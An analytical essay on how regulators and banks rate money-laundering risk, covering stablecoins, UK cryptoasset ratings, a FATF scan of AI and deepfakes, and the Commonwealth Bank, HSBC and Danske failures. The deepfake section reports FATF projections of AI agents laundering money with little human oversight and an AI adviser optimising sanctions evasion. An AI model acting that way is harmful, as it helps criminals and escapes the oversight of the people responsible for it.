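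Many countries have little reason to assume that they detect terrorist financing well. When it released its *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* in July, the FATF (2025) warned that countries do not fully understand how terrorist financing is changing. It reported that 69% of assessed jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting. FATF (2019) had reported that nearly two-thirds failed to investigate and prosecute effectively. The two figures may not cover the same countries, but they show no sign of improvement.

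The 69% figure does not measure detection directly, since a country may notice suspicious payments and then fail to build a case. Even so, when a country investigates poorly, finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. Terrorist financing is also becoming harder to investigate. The FATF described a growing threat from individuals who act alone and pay for attacks with small sums from lawful sources or petty crime.

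A long record without cases can also be used to estimate an upper limit on an event's probability. Under the rule of three, if no event occurs in *n* independent periods, the 95% upper bound on its probability per period is roughly 3/*n*. If the probability in each period is *r*, the chance of *n* periods without an event is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

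Thirty years without an event give an upper bound of about 10% on the annual probability of one. That still allows one event per decade, which may be too many if a single event could kill hundreds of people.

The rule assumes that the authorities would have detected any event. If they would detect events in only a fraction *d* of the years when events occurred, the bound rises to roughly 3/(*n* × *d*). With 20% detection, thirty years without a recorded event give a bound of about 50% a year, and ten such years give no useful bound. The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same. A new conflict nearby or a new payment service can make the earlier years a poor guide, and Papua New Guinea's assessors recognized that the country's situation could change rapidly.

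### The objection that ratings can only rise

One objection is that if assessors raise a rating when they find a case but never lower it when they find none, no evidence could show that a country is safe. Ratings would rise over time, and authorities would spend staff and money on risks that may not exist. AI developers face a similar objection when they strengthen safeguards because they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. Probability theory supports the objection. If finding a case would increase the estimated risk, a search that finds none must reduce it, even if only slightly. Every figure in the table is lower than its starting probability.

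The reply is that an absence of recorded cases should count as evidence of low risk in proportion to the effort put into detection. This is consistent with MONEYVAL's treatment of Guernsey and with the FATF's passage on the subject, which states only that an absence of cases does not *necessarily* mean low risk. But that passage does not specify how much effort is enough, so a country cannot know in advance what would justify a lower rating.

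Countries could make the rule testable by deciding beforehand which searches to run, how much abuse each should catch, and how far finding nothing would lower the rating. Estimating how much a search would catch is hard without known cases. In 2016, Malaysia asked 20 financial institutions to review the accounts of people it had listed for links to terrorism, going back 24 months before each listing. It wanted to learn how these people handled money, and found that most funded themselves from lawful sources. The same review could help with the estimate by showing how many of them the banks had failed to report at the time. A country with no listed residents could instead mix payment patterns from foreign cases into ordinary data and count how many its banks flag.

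## Cryptoassets and deepfakes: early warnings and later ratings

In 2020 the FATF assessed the risk of a type of cryptoasset that few people used and whose most worrying version had not launched. Enough time has passed to compare the FATF's forecast with what happened. HM Treasury's ratings of cryptoassets in four UK national assessments between 2015 and 2025 provide a second test. Both bodies knew what might attract criminals to the technology long before they knew of many crimes involving it.

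### The FATF's reasoning about stablecoins

A stablecoin is a cryptoasset meant to hold a steady price, usually by tracking the US dollar. The issuer typically creates one coin for each dollar it takes in and promises to buy the coin back at the same price. In June 2019, Facebook announced a stablecoin called Libra, which would have had a huge pool of potential users through the company's messaging apps. That October, the FATF warned in *Money laundering risks from “stablecoins” and other emerging assets* (2019) that such coins could lead to mass use of cryptoassets and to transfers between people without a regulated company involved. The G20 group of major economies asked the FATF for a fuller analysis.

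The FATF (2020) had little evidence of abuse, so it reasoned from what stablecoins could do. Criminals had misused some stablecoins, but not significantly more than other cryptoassets, and most cryptoasset cases involved small sums compared with cases in traditional finance.

It identified three features that could help launderers. The first was anonymity. Anyone can read the transaction records of many cryptoassets, but the records may not include names. People can also keep coins in an "unhosted wallet", which they control themselves, and pay each other without a company checking who they are. The second was global reach. The companies behind a single transfer may be in several countries, which makes it unclear who must carry out checks. The third was easier layering, which means passing money through many transactions to hide its origin. Criminals can do this more easily with cryptoassets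 because they can quickly swap one for another.

Other cryptoassets had these features too, but the FATF thought the proposed stablecoins had more potential for mass adoption. Criminals need an asset they can easily exchange, so they tend to choose popular ones. Volatile prices, complexity and a lack of trust had kept most people from paying with cryptoassets. A stable coin built into a messaging app, with a large company behind it, could overcome all three. In the FATF's view, a steady price mattered because it could attract users, not because it posed any particular laundering risk of its own.

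The FATF then asked whether its existing standards covered the companies involved. It examined the five largest stablecoins (Tether, USD Coin, Paxos, TrueCoin and Dai) and two proposed ones, Libra and Telegram's Gram. For each function, such as issuing coins or holding them for customers, it considered whether anyone would have AML duties. It expected any coin with mass-market potential to have a central body that supervisors could hold responsible and that could build controls into the coin's design.

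A fully decentralized coin, run only by software, would have no such body. The FATF recognized that this could make it more dangerous, but thought it was unlikely to be easy, secure or stable enough for widespread use. It concluded that decentralized coins posed a smaller risk overall.

### What the FATF recommended

The FATF extended its standards to cryptoassets in June 2019 and saw no need to amend them a year later. Instead, it called on all countries to implement the standards, promised to review their effect by June 2021, and said it would write guidance on stablecoins and help supervisors cooperate across borders. At the time, only 25 of its 39 members reported having the standards in their national rules, so the FATF's call to implement them mostly asked countries to finish work that was already due.

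The FATF wanted countries to address the risks before a coin launched, because doing so afterwards would be harder. Some developers planned to dissolve the company behind their coin once the software could run alone, so supervisors might only be able to demand changes before launch. The FATF's Recommendation 15 already required financial institutions to assess the risks of new products before launching them.

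The FATF also listed stronger measures against anonymous direct transfers. Countries that considered the risk "unacceptably high" could refuse to license platforms that allowed these transfers, limit the size of the transfers, or require a regulated company to take part in them. The standards did not explicitly include these measures. The FATF did not score the risk or say how many users would amount to mass adoption.

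### What happened after 2020

Libra never launched. Regulators resisted it, and its backers renamed it Diem and then sold its assets in early 2022. Telegram had abandoned Gram in May 2020, shortly before the FATF published its report.

Stablecoins grew anyway. According to the FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), there were 259 in circulation by mid-2025. Their total value reached $316 billion that October, and their daily trading volume was almost three times Bitcoin's.

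Criminal use grew too. In its 2025 update on cryptoassets, the FATF reported that most illicit activity on blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptoasset transactions, now involved stablecoins. The March 2026 report cited the analytics firm Chainalysis, which attributed 84% of the $154 billion in illicit cryptoasset transactions in 2025, or about $129 billion, to stablecoins. Chainalysis also found that illicit transactions made up less than 1% of all cryptoasset volume, according to Invezz's *FATF targets stablecoin wallets* (2026).

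The 84% figure would be unremarkable if stablecoins also accounted for 84% of legitimate transactions. But the FATF put their share of all cryptoasset transaction volume at 30%, citing another analytics firm, TRM Labs. Combining the two figures gives a rough comparison of how often each kind of asset is misused:

(0.84 / 0.30) ÷ (0.16 / 0.70) ≈ 12

By this estimate, a dollar moved in stablecoins was about 12 times as likely to be illicit as one moved in other cryptoassets. The true ratio could be quite different, because the two firms may measure volume differently. In 2020, however, the FATF had seen no significant difference between stablecoins and other cryptoassets. Still, if less than 1% of all volume is illicit, the same figures imply that less than 3% of stablecoin volume is.

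### What the FATF got right and wrong

The FATF correctly identified what would attract criminals. Criminals like stablecoins because the price is steady and buyers are easy to find, and the unlicensed brokers who turn cryptoassets into cash typically ask for them. Launderers also use unhosted wallets and providers in countries with weak rules, both of which the FATF had listed as remaining risks in 2020.

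It was less accurate about how stablecoins would spread. It expected large technology, telecommunications or financial firms to drive mass adoption, but much of the growth came from coins that already existed, such as Tether. Regulators' resistance contributed to Libra's failure, so the FATF's warnings may have helped prevent what it warned about, and the failure does not prove that it overestimated the danger. An AI developer that withholds a dangerous model would find it just as hard to prove that its caution was justified.

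The 2020 analysis also left out a major group of users because it covered money laundering and terrorist financing but not proliferation financing, which Recommendation 1 did not yet include. North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.46 billion in cryptoassets in February 2025, and they often convert stolen funds into stablecoins before cashing out. North Korean entities have also used Tether in deals for military equipment and for copper used in munitions.

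The FATF probably expected too much of central issuers as well. An issuer can often freeze coins at a particular address, and it checks the customers who buy from it directly. But most illicit activity happens in the secondary market, among later holders whom the issuer may never have checked. The FATF's 2021 guidance also clarified that issuing a coin does not by itself create AML duties, though exchanging or transferring coins for customers does.

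### Decentralized coins

The FATF was right that decentralized coins would not reach mass adoption in the years that followed. In mid-2025, 90% of stablecoins were centralized. Coins backed by other cryptoassets, which software often manages, accounted for 3% of stablecoin activity, and coins that rely on algorithms to hold their price accounted for 0.2%.

The FATF also concluded that low adoption would keep the risk small, but that is less certain. A sanctioned government only needs a coin with enough buyers and sellers for its own transactions, not one that the general public uses. If the 3% share also applied to market value, coins backed by other cryptoassets would be worth more than $9 billion.

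In mid-2025, Iran's Revolutionary Guard lost access to some of its Tether coins when addresses linked to it were frozen. The FATF warned that this might encourage sanctioned Iranian entities to move to coins without a freeze function, such as Dai, one of the five it had examined in 2020. It did not report that they had done so. If they do, safeguards on centralized coins will have made a decentralized one more attractive, an effect that would be missed by assessing each coin separately.

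In July, the FATF (2026) reported that a financial conglomerate with links to criminal networks was developing its own stablecoin, designed to resist freezing and seizure. In 2020 the FATF had treated a stablecoin's central body as an important safeguard because supervisors could hold it responsible, but that safeguard fails if the body works with criminals.

### A warning without a threshold

In 2019 the FATF named mass adoption and direct transfers between people as two developments to watch. It had no threshold for mass adoption. When it tried to measure direct transfers in 2021, the data from different analytics companies disagreed so much that it could not give definitive figures. In 2026 it still found the scale of direct transfers hard to estimate.

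The FATF continued to review the risk and publish guidance, but nothing in its 2020 plan required stronger measures once stablecoins reached a certain size. By March 2026, relatively few countries had rules designed for stablecoins. The law firm CMS (2026) noted that the FATF's standards still did not require any rules for stablecoins beyond those for cryptoasset businesses in general.

Stricter standards might not have prevented much of the abuse, since many launderers use brokers who ignore the existing standards. Countries were also slow to adopt the rules they had agreed on. The "travel rule", which requires cryptoasset businesses to collect and exchange information about senders and recipients, has been part of the standards since 2019. The FATF found in July 2026 that 83% of the jurisdictions it surveyed had passed laws to implement it, up from 73% a year earlier.

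### The UK's four ratings

The UK government's *UK national risk assessment of money laundering and terrorist financing* (2015) rated the money-laundering risk from "digital currencies" as low. CoinDesk's *UK Treasury* (2015) reported that this was the lowest rating of any channel in the assessment and quoted a warning that the risk could rise if more people in the UK used digital currencies. The Paypers' *UK treasury finds digital currencies pose low money laundering risk* (2015) reported that there were too few case studies to support firm conclusions. HM Treasury was already concerned about anonymity, fast payments and cross-border transfers, much the same features that the FATF emphasized in 2020.

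Digital currencies were still rated low risk for money laundering in October 2017. CTMfile, a news site for corporate treasurers, reported that this was because there was "little evidence" that they were an established laundering tool. Some criminals did use them to "launder low amounts at high volume", according to a passage quoted in CoinDesk's *UK Treasury* (2017). According to an extract in Crowdfund Insider, digital currencies had become only marginally more mainstream since 2015, but newer ones with stronger anonymity were taking market share from Bitcoin.

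Electronic money, such as the balance on a prepaid card, received a medium rating in 2017. CTMfile reported that the Treasury cited existing controls and the limited scope for laundering large sums, and took the small number of known cases as evidence of that limited scope.

The Treasury published its next assessment, the *National risk assessment of money laundering and terrorist financing 2020* (2020), in December 2020. It now rated cryptoassets as medium risk and kept electronic money at medium. Both moved to high in 2025, as GRC Report's *UK's 2025 National Risk Assessment Signals New Era* noted. In its *National Risk Assessment of Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing 2025* (2025), the Treasury said it had considered cryptoassets a growing risk in 2020 because of their anonymity, speed, global reach and increasing adoption. It based the new high rating on greater criminal use, larger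 volumes and more exposure to high-risk countries, and said it also understood the risk better.

| Assessment | Cryptoassets | Electronic money |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Low | Medium |
| December 2020 | Medium | Medium |
| July 2025 | High | High |

### Did the ratings rise before the abuse?

The UK came closest to an early warning when it raised its cryptoasset risk rating from low to medium. The Treasury cited the technology and its growing use, not a particular number of cases. But it had known about anonymity and cross-border transfers since 2015, so growing use explains the timing of the increase better than those features alone.

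The rating rose to high after evidence of abuse had accumulated. The Treasury reported that cryptoassets had appeared increasingly often in money laundering intelligence over the previous five to six years, so the increase began around the time of the 2020 assessment or slightly before. The National Crime Agency estimated that $1.7 billion to $5.1 billion in illicit cryptoasset transactions were linked to the UK each year.

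The Treasury was also late to raise its rating for electronic money. Annual payments through the sector, which includes other non-bank payment firms, rose from £921 billion in 2020 to £2.06 trillion in 2023, two years before the rating went up. In one case, criminals ran an unregulated banking platform that gave about 60,000 companies virtual accounts through an authorized UK electronic money firm. The platform operated for around seven years and was laundering about £2.5 billion a year by the end, so at least some of the laundering probably happened while the sector was rated medium.

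The UK began regulating cryptoasset businesses while its most recent published risk rating for cryptoassets was still low. Since January 2020, exchanges and companies that hold cryptoassets for customers have had to register for AML supervision. The FATF had told countries in June 2019 to either regulate such businesses or prohibit them. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has since applied a demanding standard, which 86% of applicants failed to meet.

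### The case for the low ratings

The Treasury can reasonably argue that its ratings were correct when it made them. Its scoring method takes into account the scale of a risk, and criminals cannot launder much money through an asset that few people use. A high rating in 2015 could have drawn staff away from work on banks and cash, which criminals were using far more. The Treasury also said at the time that the risk could rise as more people used cryptoassets, and the risk later rose.

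This defense is persuasive for 2015 and probably for 2017, when cryptoassets were only slightly more mainstream, but less so for the years after 2020. The FCA estimated that 4.4% of UK adults (about 2.2 million people) owned cryptoassets in 2021 and 12% (7 million) in 2024. The rating stayed at medium for more than four and a half years because the Treasury did not publish another assessment until July 2025.

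The defense also assumes that few known cases meant little abuse. In 2015 the Treasury listed digital currencies' lack of interaction with the regulated sector as a vulnerability, which would also have made abuse harder to detect. Until 2020, the exchanges best placed to notice laundering were not under AML supervision. The Treasury acknowledged in 2025 that some of the growth in intelligence came from new reporting requirements. Abuse may therefore have been more common in 2015 and 2017 than was recorded, although the low use of digital currencies limited how much there could have been.

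The Treasury's 2015 warning did not define "more prevalent". The Treasury could have kept the low rating and still prepared for growth by deciding in advance what level of use would require a new assessment. The FCA's figures suggest that a threshold of 5% of adults owning cryptoassets, for example, would have triggered a review between 2021 and 2024.

The rating for terrorist financing shows how much scale matters to the Treasury. In 2021 a UK court convicted Hisham Chaudhary, who had converted about £55,000 into Bitcoin to help free Islamic State supporters from camps in Syria. The Treasury found that such cases had become more common by 2025, but it kept the terrorist financing risk of cryptoasset firms at medium because terrorist financing through them had grown less in scale than money laundering had.

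### The FATF's scan of AI and deepfakes

In December 2025, the FATF published a *Horizon Scan* on AI and deepfakes. Deepfakes are AI-generated videos, images or recordings that convincingly imitate real people. Criminals can use them to deceive victims or to pass banks' identity checks on new customers. The first part of the scan draws mostly on cases from national authorities, while the second looks ahead to other uses of AI.

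| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Criminals combine stolen documents into false identities and open bank accounts | Cases in one country |
| Deepfakes of executives on a video call persuade a finance chief to send $25 million | One case |
| Fake news broadcasts promote a fraudulent share offering, and deepfakes help the criminals pass wallet providers' checks | One case |
| Launderers train AI on ordinary customers' payments so that their own look normal | Projection |
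| AI agents launder money with little human oversight | Projection |
| An AI adviser finds the best routes for evading sanctions | Scenario, with no case identified |
| "General AI" with human-like reasoning designs whole laundering schemes | Projection about a technology the FATF calls theoretical |

The false-identity cases are the most relevant to AML because criminals defeated identity checks, one of its main controls. The video call was a fraud that produced money that had to be laundered, but it does not show that deepfakes made the laundering easier. The FATF scan describes deepfakes as increasingly common but gives no figures, so a bank cannot use it to estimate how often its identity checks might fail.

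The second part does not always separate evidence from speculation. The FATF said that several of its four scenarios were based on real cases but did not identify which ones. One scenario, which could be real or invented, describes AI agents that move millions of dollars a month through hundreds of accounts belonging to recruited helpers. The FATF also wrote that "future money launderers could" use AI to imitate normal payments, then two pages later described criminals as already able to do so, without citing a case. An assessor would have to establish which claims had evidence behind them before using the scan to rate risks.

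The FATF's stablecoin report was more useful in this respect because it explained what was holding back adoption and how new products might remove those obstacles, so supervisors knew what to watch. The FATF could have done the same for AI agents by asking what currently prevents them from laundering money without help, such as the need for bank accounts in other people's names. Authorities could then have monitored whether those obstacles were weakening.

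The scan also led to less action. The FATF recommended better identity checks, training and cooperation, and pointed to the existing duty to assess new technologies. It ended by calling for "enhanced vigilance and continuous innovation". It did not rate any of the risks, set a date for another review or say what evidence would justify stronger measures. This is consistent with its general rule that countries can record emerging risks without scoring them.

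In March 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Law notified dealers in precious stones and metals of the scan and the new stablecoin report in *FATF Publications* (2026). The ministry advised them to review their controls against deepfakes and reminded them of existing duties. The notice's only numerical threshold, which requires identity checks for cryptoasset payments above S$20,000, was already law.

By July 2026 the FATF was reporting that the misuse of AI in cryptoasset crime was "growing at scale". Its announcement mentioned deepfakes, false identities and recruitment scams, but not AI agents that launder money on their own. Such agents would be hard to detect if their transactions looked like ordinary payments.

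## Failures at Commonwealth Bank, HSBC and Danske Bank

Governments and the FATF rate money-laundering risks for whole countries and sectors. Banks must also rate their own products, customers and markets, and they use those ratings to help decide which payments to examine. Three banks got this badly wrong, and their failures are publicly documented in detail. Commonwealth Bank of Australia launched a new kind of cash machine without assessing its money-laundering risk. HSBC's US arm kept Mexico in its lowest risk category despite years of public warnings. Danske Bank knew that its Estonian branch had high-risk foreign customers but wrongly believed that the branch's controls were adequate.

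### The duty to assess before launch

The FATF's Recommendation 15, adopted in February 2012, requires financial institutions to assess the money-laundering and terrorist-financing risks of a new product, business practice or delivery method before they launch it. The same applies when they use new technology for an existing service. They must then take appropriate measures against the risks they find.

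The Federal Court of Australia's judgment against Commonwealth Bank, *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), sets out two requirements of Australian law. Each bank must design an AML program that enables it to assess new delivery methods and technologies before adopting them, and it must follow that program. A bank that skips an assessment therefore breaks the law by failing to follow its own program.

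### Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines

Commonwealth Bank installed its first five "intelligent deposit machines" in May 2012 while replacing old ATMs. The machines counted cash and credited it to a customer's account at once, and the money could then be transferred anywhere, including abroad. Depositors could use a card from any bank and remain anonymous. The bank set no limit on how much they could deposit.

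Commonwealth Bank of Australia later agreed with AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency and AML regulator, that these risks had been "high and obvious" from the start. The agreed facts accompany the bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

The project team considered laundering and built an automatic process to report cash deposits of A$10,000 or more, which Australian banks must report. It also applied the bank's usual transaction monitoring to the machines. The team included people responsible for preparing risk assessments, and the bank had already assessed its ordinary ATMs, but the bank overlooked that nobody had assessed the new machines. The team may have missed this more easily because the machines were replacing ATMs, although they gave instant credit for anonymous cash, which made them much more useful to launderers.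 An AI developer could make the same mistake by relying on its assessment of an earlier model when the new one can do more.

The machines took in A$868,825 in their first month. By May 2017 the bank had 805 machines taking in about A$1.7 billion a month. Monthly deposits had grown almost 2,000-fold because there were 161 times as many machines and each took in about 12 times as much cash on average. The features that made the machines dangerous were already present in 2012, though an assessor could reasonably have judged the sums at stake to be small then. The bank's own procedures called for periodic reviews that could have detected the growth.

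From March 2014, the bank sent AUSTRAC suspicious activity reports about possible laundering through the machines. By July 2015, it knew that criminal syndicates had laundered several million dollars through them, and it was in contact with the federal police. It first assessed the machines that month, more than three years after launch, and rated their inherent risk high. But it did not follow its own procedures for the assessment and added no suitable new controls.

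In December 2015 AUSTRAC sent a confidential briefing to several banks, including Commonwealth Bank. It described anonymous deposits without a daily limit as a "significant vulnerability". Commonwealth Bank did not set a limit or carry out a new assessment in response.

### A high risk rated low

Commonwealth Bank assessed the machines again in July 2016. It still rated their inherent risk high, but it now rated the residual risk low because its monitoring was producing suspicious activity reports. This was poor reasoning, because such reports show that monitoring catches some launderers but not how many it misses.

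The bank also had specific reasons to doubt its monitoring. From October 2012, an error in merging data prevented some automatic alerts on 778,370 accounts. The bank discovered the error in June 2014 but did not fully restore monitoring until October 2015. Its staff had also misread the law and followed a policy of not reporting a customer twice within three months for similar behavior.

Even effective monitoring could not have replaced a deposit limit, because an alert comes after the deposit, when the money may already be abroad. When the bank decided to close a suspicious customer's accounts, it gave 30 days' notice, and in 20 cases the laundering continued during that period.

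AMLA's method for scoring firms would rule out such a low rating. The lowest inherent risk score that counts as high is 3.25, and averaging it with the best controls score, 1, gives about 2.1, which is medium. A bank could set a similar floor for its products.

AUSTRAC sued Commonwealth Bank in August 2017. That November, the bank introduced its first deposit limit, A$20,000 a day into personal accounts with the bank's own cards. The limit applied to cards rather than accounts, so a launderer could get around it by using several cards or one from another bank. In April 2018 the bank replaced it with a limit of A$10,000 a day per account, with exceptions for some businesses. The bank accepted that introducing limits earlier would have disrupted laundering by drug syndicates.

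According to the agreed facts, these failures resulted from inadequate oversight, accountability and resources. The court found no deliberate intention to break the law. The bank had a commercial reason to avoid limits, since they would make the machines less useful to shops with large cash takings, and it later exempted some of those customers. But the agreed facts don't show that anyone rejected a limit for this reason.

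### The 53,506 late reports and the penalty

The bank's process for reporting large cash deposits failed separately. Its software found machine deposits by searching for two transaction codes. In November 2012 the bank introduced a third code to remove an error message from its online banking site, but nobody added it to the search. For almost three years, the software missed every deposit with the new code.

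Commonwealth Bank failed to report 53,506 cash deposits worth A$624.7 million, about 95% of those it should have reported from its deposit machines. The missing reports equaled only 2.3% of the roughly 2.3 million large-cash reports the bank filed over the period, so its overall total gave little sign of the problem. The bank would have found the problem quickly by matching deposits at the machines with reports, a check it introduced in September 2017.

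AUSTRAC noticed the gap in August 2015, when it could not find the cash reports for two large deposits mentioned in one of the bank's suspicious activity reports. The bank investigated and filed all the missing reports by late September. About 3% of them, covering A$17.5 million, related to laundering syndicates under police investigation or to connected accounts.

In June 2018 the Federal Court approved a A$700 million penalty against Commonwealth Bank, equal to about 7% of the bank's after-tax profit in its 2017 financial year. AUSTRAC had expected it to be the largest civil penalty in Australian corporate history.

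| Failure | Share of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate risk assessments and controls for the machines | A$180 million |
| Insufficient monitoring of 80 customers | A$170 million |
| Late reports of large cash deposits | A$125 million |
| Late or missing suspicious activity reports | A$125 million |
| Missing automatic alerts on 778,370 accounts | A$100 million |

The 53,506 late reports made up most of the breaches, but the largest share of the penalty was for 14 others. The bank failed seven times to assess the machines properly and seven times to introduce sufficient controls. The court accepted that each of the 14 should count separately, whereas the late reports all came from one coding mistake.

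### HSBC's rating for Mexico

HSBC Bank USA placed every country in one of four risk categories (standard, medium, cautionary or high). Customers' own risk categories depended mainly on their country. The bank used an automated system to flag suspicious wire transfers, but from 2006 to 2009 it knowingly set the system to skip customers in standard and medium countries unless the bank had classified them as high-risk for another reason.

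The bank rated Mexico standard, its lowest risk category, from at least 2006 until May 2009, when it raised the rating directly to high. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which HSBC accepted as accurate, the system did not monitor more than 316,000 transfers from HSBC Mexico in that period, worth over $670 billion. Under the same settings, it skipped over two-thirds of all the bank's wire transfers from 2006 to 2009, worth more than $200 trillion.

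The $670 billion is the total value of the unmonitored transfers, whether legitimate or not. The Department of Justice found that at least $881 million in drug money was laundered through HSBC Bank USA, which is about 0.13% of that total. Some of the drug money reached the bank as physical cash, so the proven share of the transfers was below 0.13%. The true share could be larger, because the bank did not monitor the transfers.

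The bank had plenty of evidence against the rating. The US State Department named Mexico a "jurisdiction of primary concern" for money laundering in 2000, and from 2002 it described the drug trade as the main source of funds laundered through the Mexican financial system. In April 2006 the US financial intelligence unit, FinCEN, warned banks that smugglers were taking drug cash to Mexico and that it could then return to the United States.

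In 2007 and 2008, federal investigations into two money-transfer businesses with accounts at HSBC Mexico became public. An investigation into the US bank Wachovia, which had failed to monitor transfers from Mexican currency exchange houses, became public in April 2008. These investigations were warnings for HSBC Bank USA, which was making much the same mistake as Wachovia at the time. Many of its AML officers and executives knew about the investigations when they became public.

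The bank's own monitoring was unlikely to correct the rating, because when a low rating turns off monitoring, the bank stops collecting the evidence that might show the rating is wrong.

### What HSBC knew and failed to pass on

US law required HSBC Bank USA to run an effective AML program and to carry out due diligence on foreign banks that held accounts with it, which included considering each foreign bank's market and AML record. The law made no exception for banks in the same group, but HSBC Bank USA had a written policy of not carrying out due diligence on other HSBC companies.

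Due diligence on HSBC Mexico would have found serious problems. When HSBC bought its predecessor, Bital, in 2002, the group's head of compliance acknowledged that Bital had no recognizable compliance or money laundering function. In January 2006 HSBC Mexico audited its dollar accounts in the Cayman Islands and found that more than half of those it examined lacked proper customer information. The number of Cayman accounts grew from about 1,500 at that time to 35,000 by 2008.

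In February 2008 officials told HSBC Mexico's chief executive that Mexican police had a recording of a drug lord recommending the bank for laundering money. The chief executive immediately informed the group's chief executive and its heads of legal affairs, audit and compliance, but the group did not adequately warn HSBC Bank USA. HSBC Bank USA's top compliance officer learned of the problems only in 2010, during the US investigation. When she asked why nobody had told her earlier, the group's head of compliance replied that HSBC did not "air the dirty linen of one affiliate with another".

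The American bank set the rating without the most alarming evidence, which the group had but did not share. This made the rating harder to correct but does not excuse it, because the public warnings were enough to justify a higher one.

Cost was the main incentive against acting. In 2007 senior executives told the AML department to freeze staff numbers to cut costs and increase the return on equity. By March 2008, four employees were reviewing 13,000 to 15,000 wire transfer alerts a month, or more than 150 per person each working day. A higher rating for Mexico would have sent them more alerts. HSBC did not admit to keeping the rating low for this reason, but it clearly lacked the staff to act on a higher one. By December 2012 it had about 430 people doing the same work.

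HSBC Bank USA also reduced its monitoring of physical cash. In July 2006, less than three months after FinCEN's warning, it stopped monthly checks of the dollars it bought from other HSBC companies. Between then and the end of 2008, it bought over $9.4 billion in cash from HSBC Mexico.

In December 2012, HSBC settled for about $1.9 billion, forfeiting $1.256 billion and agreeing to pay $665 million in civil penalties, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration. The settlement also covered payments for banks in sanctioned countries such as Iran and Sudan, so the total cannot be attributed to the Mexico rating alone.

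Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after five years if HSBC met its commitments, including accepting an independent monitor. No executives faced charges, and the former regulator William Black complained of "impunity" in the Los Angeles Times' *HSBC to pay $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money-laundering case*. Bloomberg's *HSBC Escapes Prosecution as U.S. Ends 5-Year Deferred Deal* (2017) reported that the agreement expired in December 2017.

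### Danske Bank's foreign customers in Estonia

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, acquired its Estonian business in 2007 when it bought Finland's Sampo Bank. At any one time, the business had 3,000 to 4,000 customers from outside Estonia in a separate portfolio, including some from Russia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine. Danske knew that these customers carried a high inherent risk, but it misjudged the residual risk because head office believed for years that the branch had suitable safeguards.

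The fullest public account is Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018). The Danish law firm carried out the inquiry for Danske, which it also advised on other matters, so it did not call its work "impartial". It found that the board, the chairman and the chief executive had not breached their legal obligations to the bank. That finding needs more caution than the inquiry's dates and documents, because the firm was judging its own client's leaders.

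About €200 billion flowed through the accounts between 2007 and 2015. This figure covers all the money that customers received from outside and then sent on, whether or not it was criminal. Bruun & Hjejle expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious but could not say how large. By September 2018 the investigators had examined about 6,200 customers and considered the vast majority suspicious, but they had started with those who met the most risk indicators, so the proportion among the rest was probably lower. The branch had reported only 653 of the portfolio's roughly 10,000 customers to the authorities.

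### Who received the warnings

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What Danske did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Estonia's financial regulator criticized the Estonian bank's controls | The Estonian bank | Changed procedures enough to satisfy the regulator in 2009 |
| 2007 | Russia's central bank described possible tax evasion and money laundering worth "billions of rubles monthly" | Head office, through the Danish regulator | Failed to conclude that customers were evading the controls |
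| April 2013 | The Danish regulator asked again about the branch's Russian customers | Head office's legal department | Relied on reassurances from the branch |
| June 2013 | A bank that handled the branch's dollar payments wanted to leave because of AML concerns | A member of the Executive Board (Danske's top managers) | Began a review of the portfolio but never properly completed it |
| December 2013 | A whistleblower at the branch reported that it was knowingly dealing with criminals | One member of the Executive Board, and staff in Baltic banking, compliance and internal audit | Confirmed some allegations but did not investigate them properly |
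| Early 2014 | Internal auditors found serious weaknesses in the branch's controls | Members of the Executive Board | Worked on procedures while the portfolio stayed open |
| December 2014 | Estonia's regulator issued a highly critical inspection report | The branch | Began a proper closure in the second half of 2015 |

A Danish court ruling identified the bank that wanted to leave as JPMorgan and the whistleblower as Howard Wilkinson. On 27 December 2013, Wilkinson reported by email that a customer had filed false accounts with Britain's company register. He said that the branch kept the customer after learning of this, and that an employee helped it file new accounts that were also false.

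Senior managers received less information than the four original recipients. The Executive Board heard about the report on 7 January but did not get a copy. The Audit Committee heard later that month that internal auditors were investigating, but the minutes do not show that anyone mentioned a whistleblower. In a letter dated 13 January, the auditors confirmed some of the allegations and found that account managers had too many customers to monitor them effectively, but they saw nothing that the bank needed to report to the regulator immediately.

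Estonian law required the branch to report a customer when it had reasonable grounds for suspicion, even without proof of a crime. It also required the branch to establish who owned its customers, monitor their payments and take extra care where the risk was higher. These duties do not depend on knowing whether the money came from crime, because a branch that sees only one link in a chain of payments can rarely tell.

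### Why the business stayed open

Danske's head office had little independent knowledge of the branch and depended on information from the people whose work it was supposed to check. In 2008 Danske abandoned a plan to move its Baltic banks onto the group's computer system because of the cost and effort, so the group's monitoring did not cover the branch. Many customer files were also in Estonian or Russian.

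That information was usually reassuring. The branch wrote the minutes of its April 2013 meeting with the Estonian regulator, and stated in them that its AML rules met the requirements. When the regulator reviewed the draft, it added that the branch's appetite for risk appeared above average for Estonia. Danske passed the minutes to the Danish regulator, and Bruun & Hjejle concluded that head office had relied too heavily on the minutes.

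Internal reviews were no better. In November 2012, Danske's auditors gave the branch's AML work the best of four grades and made no recommendations. That year, the group's compliance department rated all but two areas of the branch green, the best of three grades, while noting in the same report that the branch did not screen incoming payments. The bank then had no AML officer for most of 2013, although Danish law required one.

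Regulators also reassured each other. The Danish FSA, Denmark's financial regulator, later explained that its Estonian counterpart had found in 2009 that the branch had dealt appropriately with the 2007 order. But the follow-up tested how the branch had responded to known criticisms, so it could not show that the controls would catch problems nobody had yet identified.

Danske also had a financial reason to keep the customers. A presentation that managers drafted in 2013 listed the branch's reliance on Russian business customers, who generated 35% of its profit, as a threat, and AML controls as a strength. During the business review later that year, some managers recognized that unusually high profit is often a warning sign. When a member of the Executive Board suggested in October that the business might need to shrink, the chief executive called for a "middle ground" and a later discussion.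 The investigators found no sign of follow-up.

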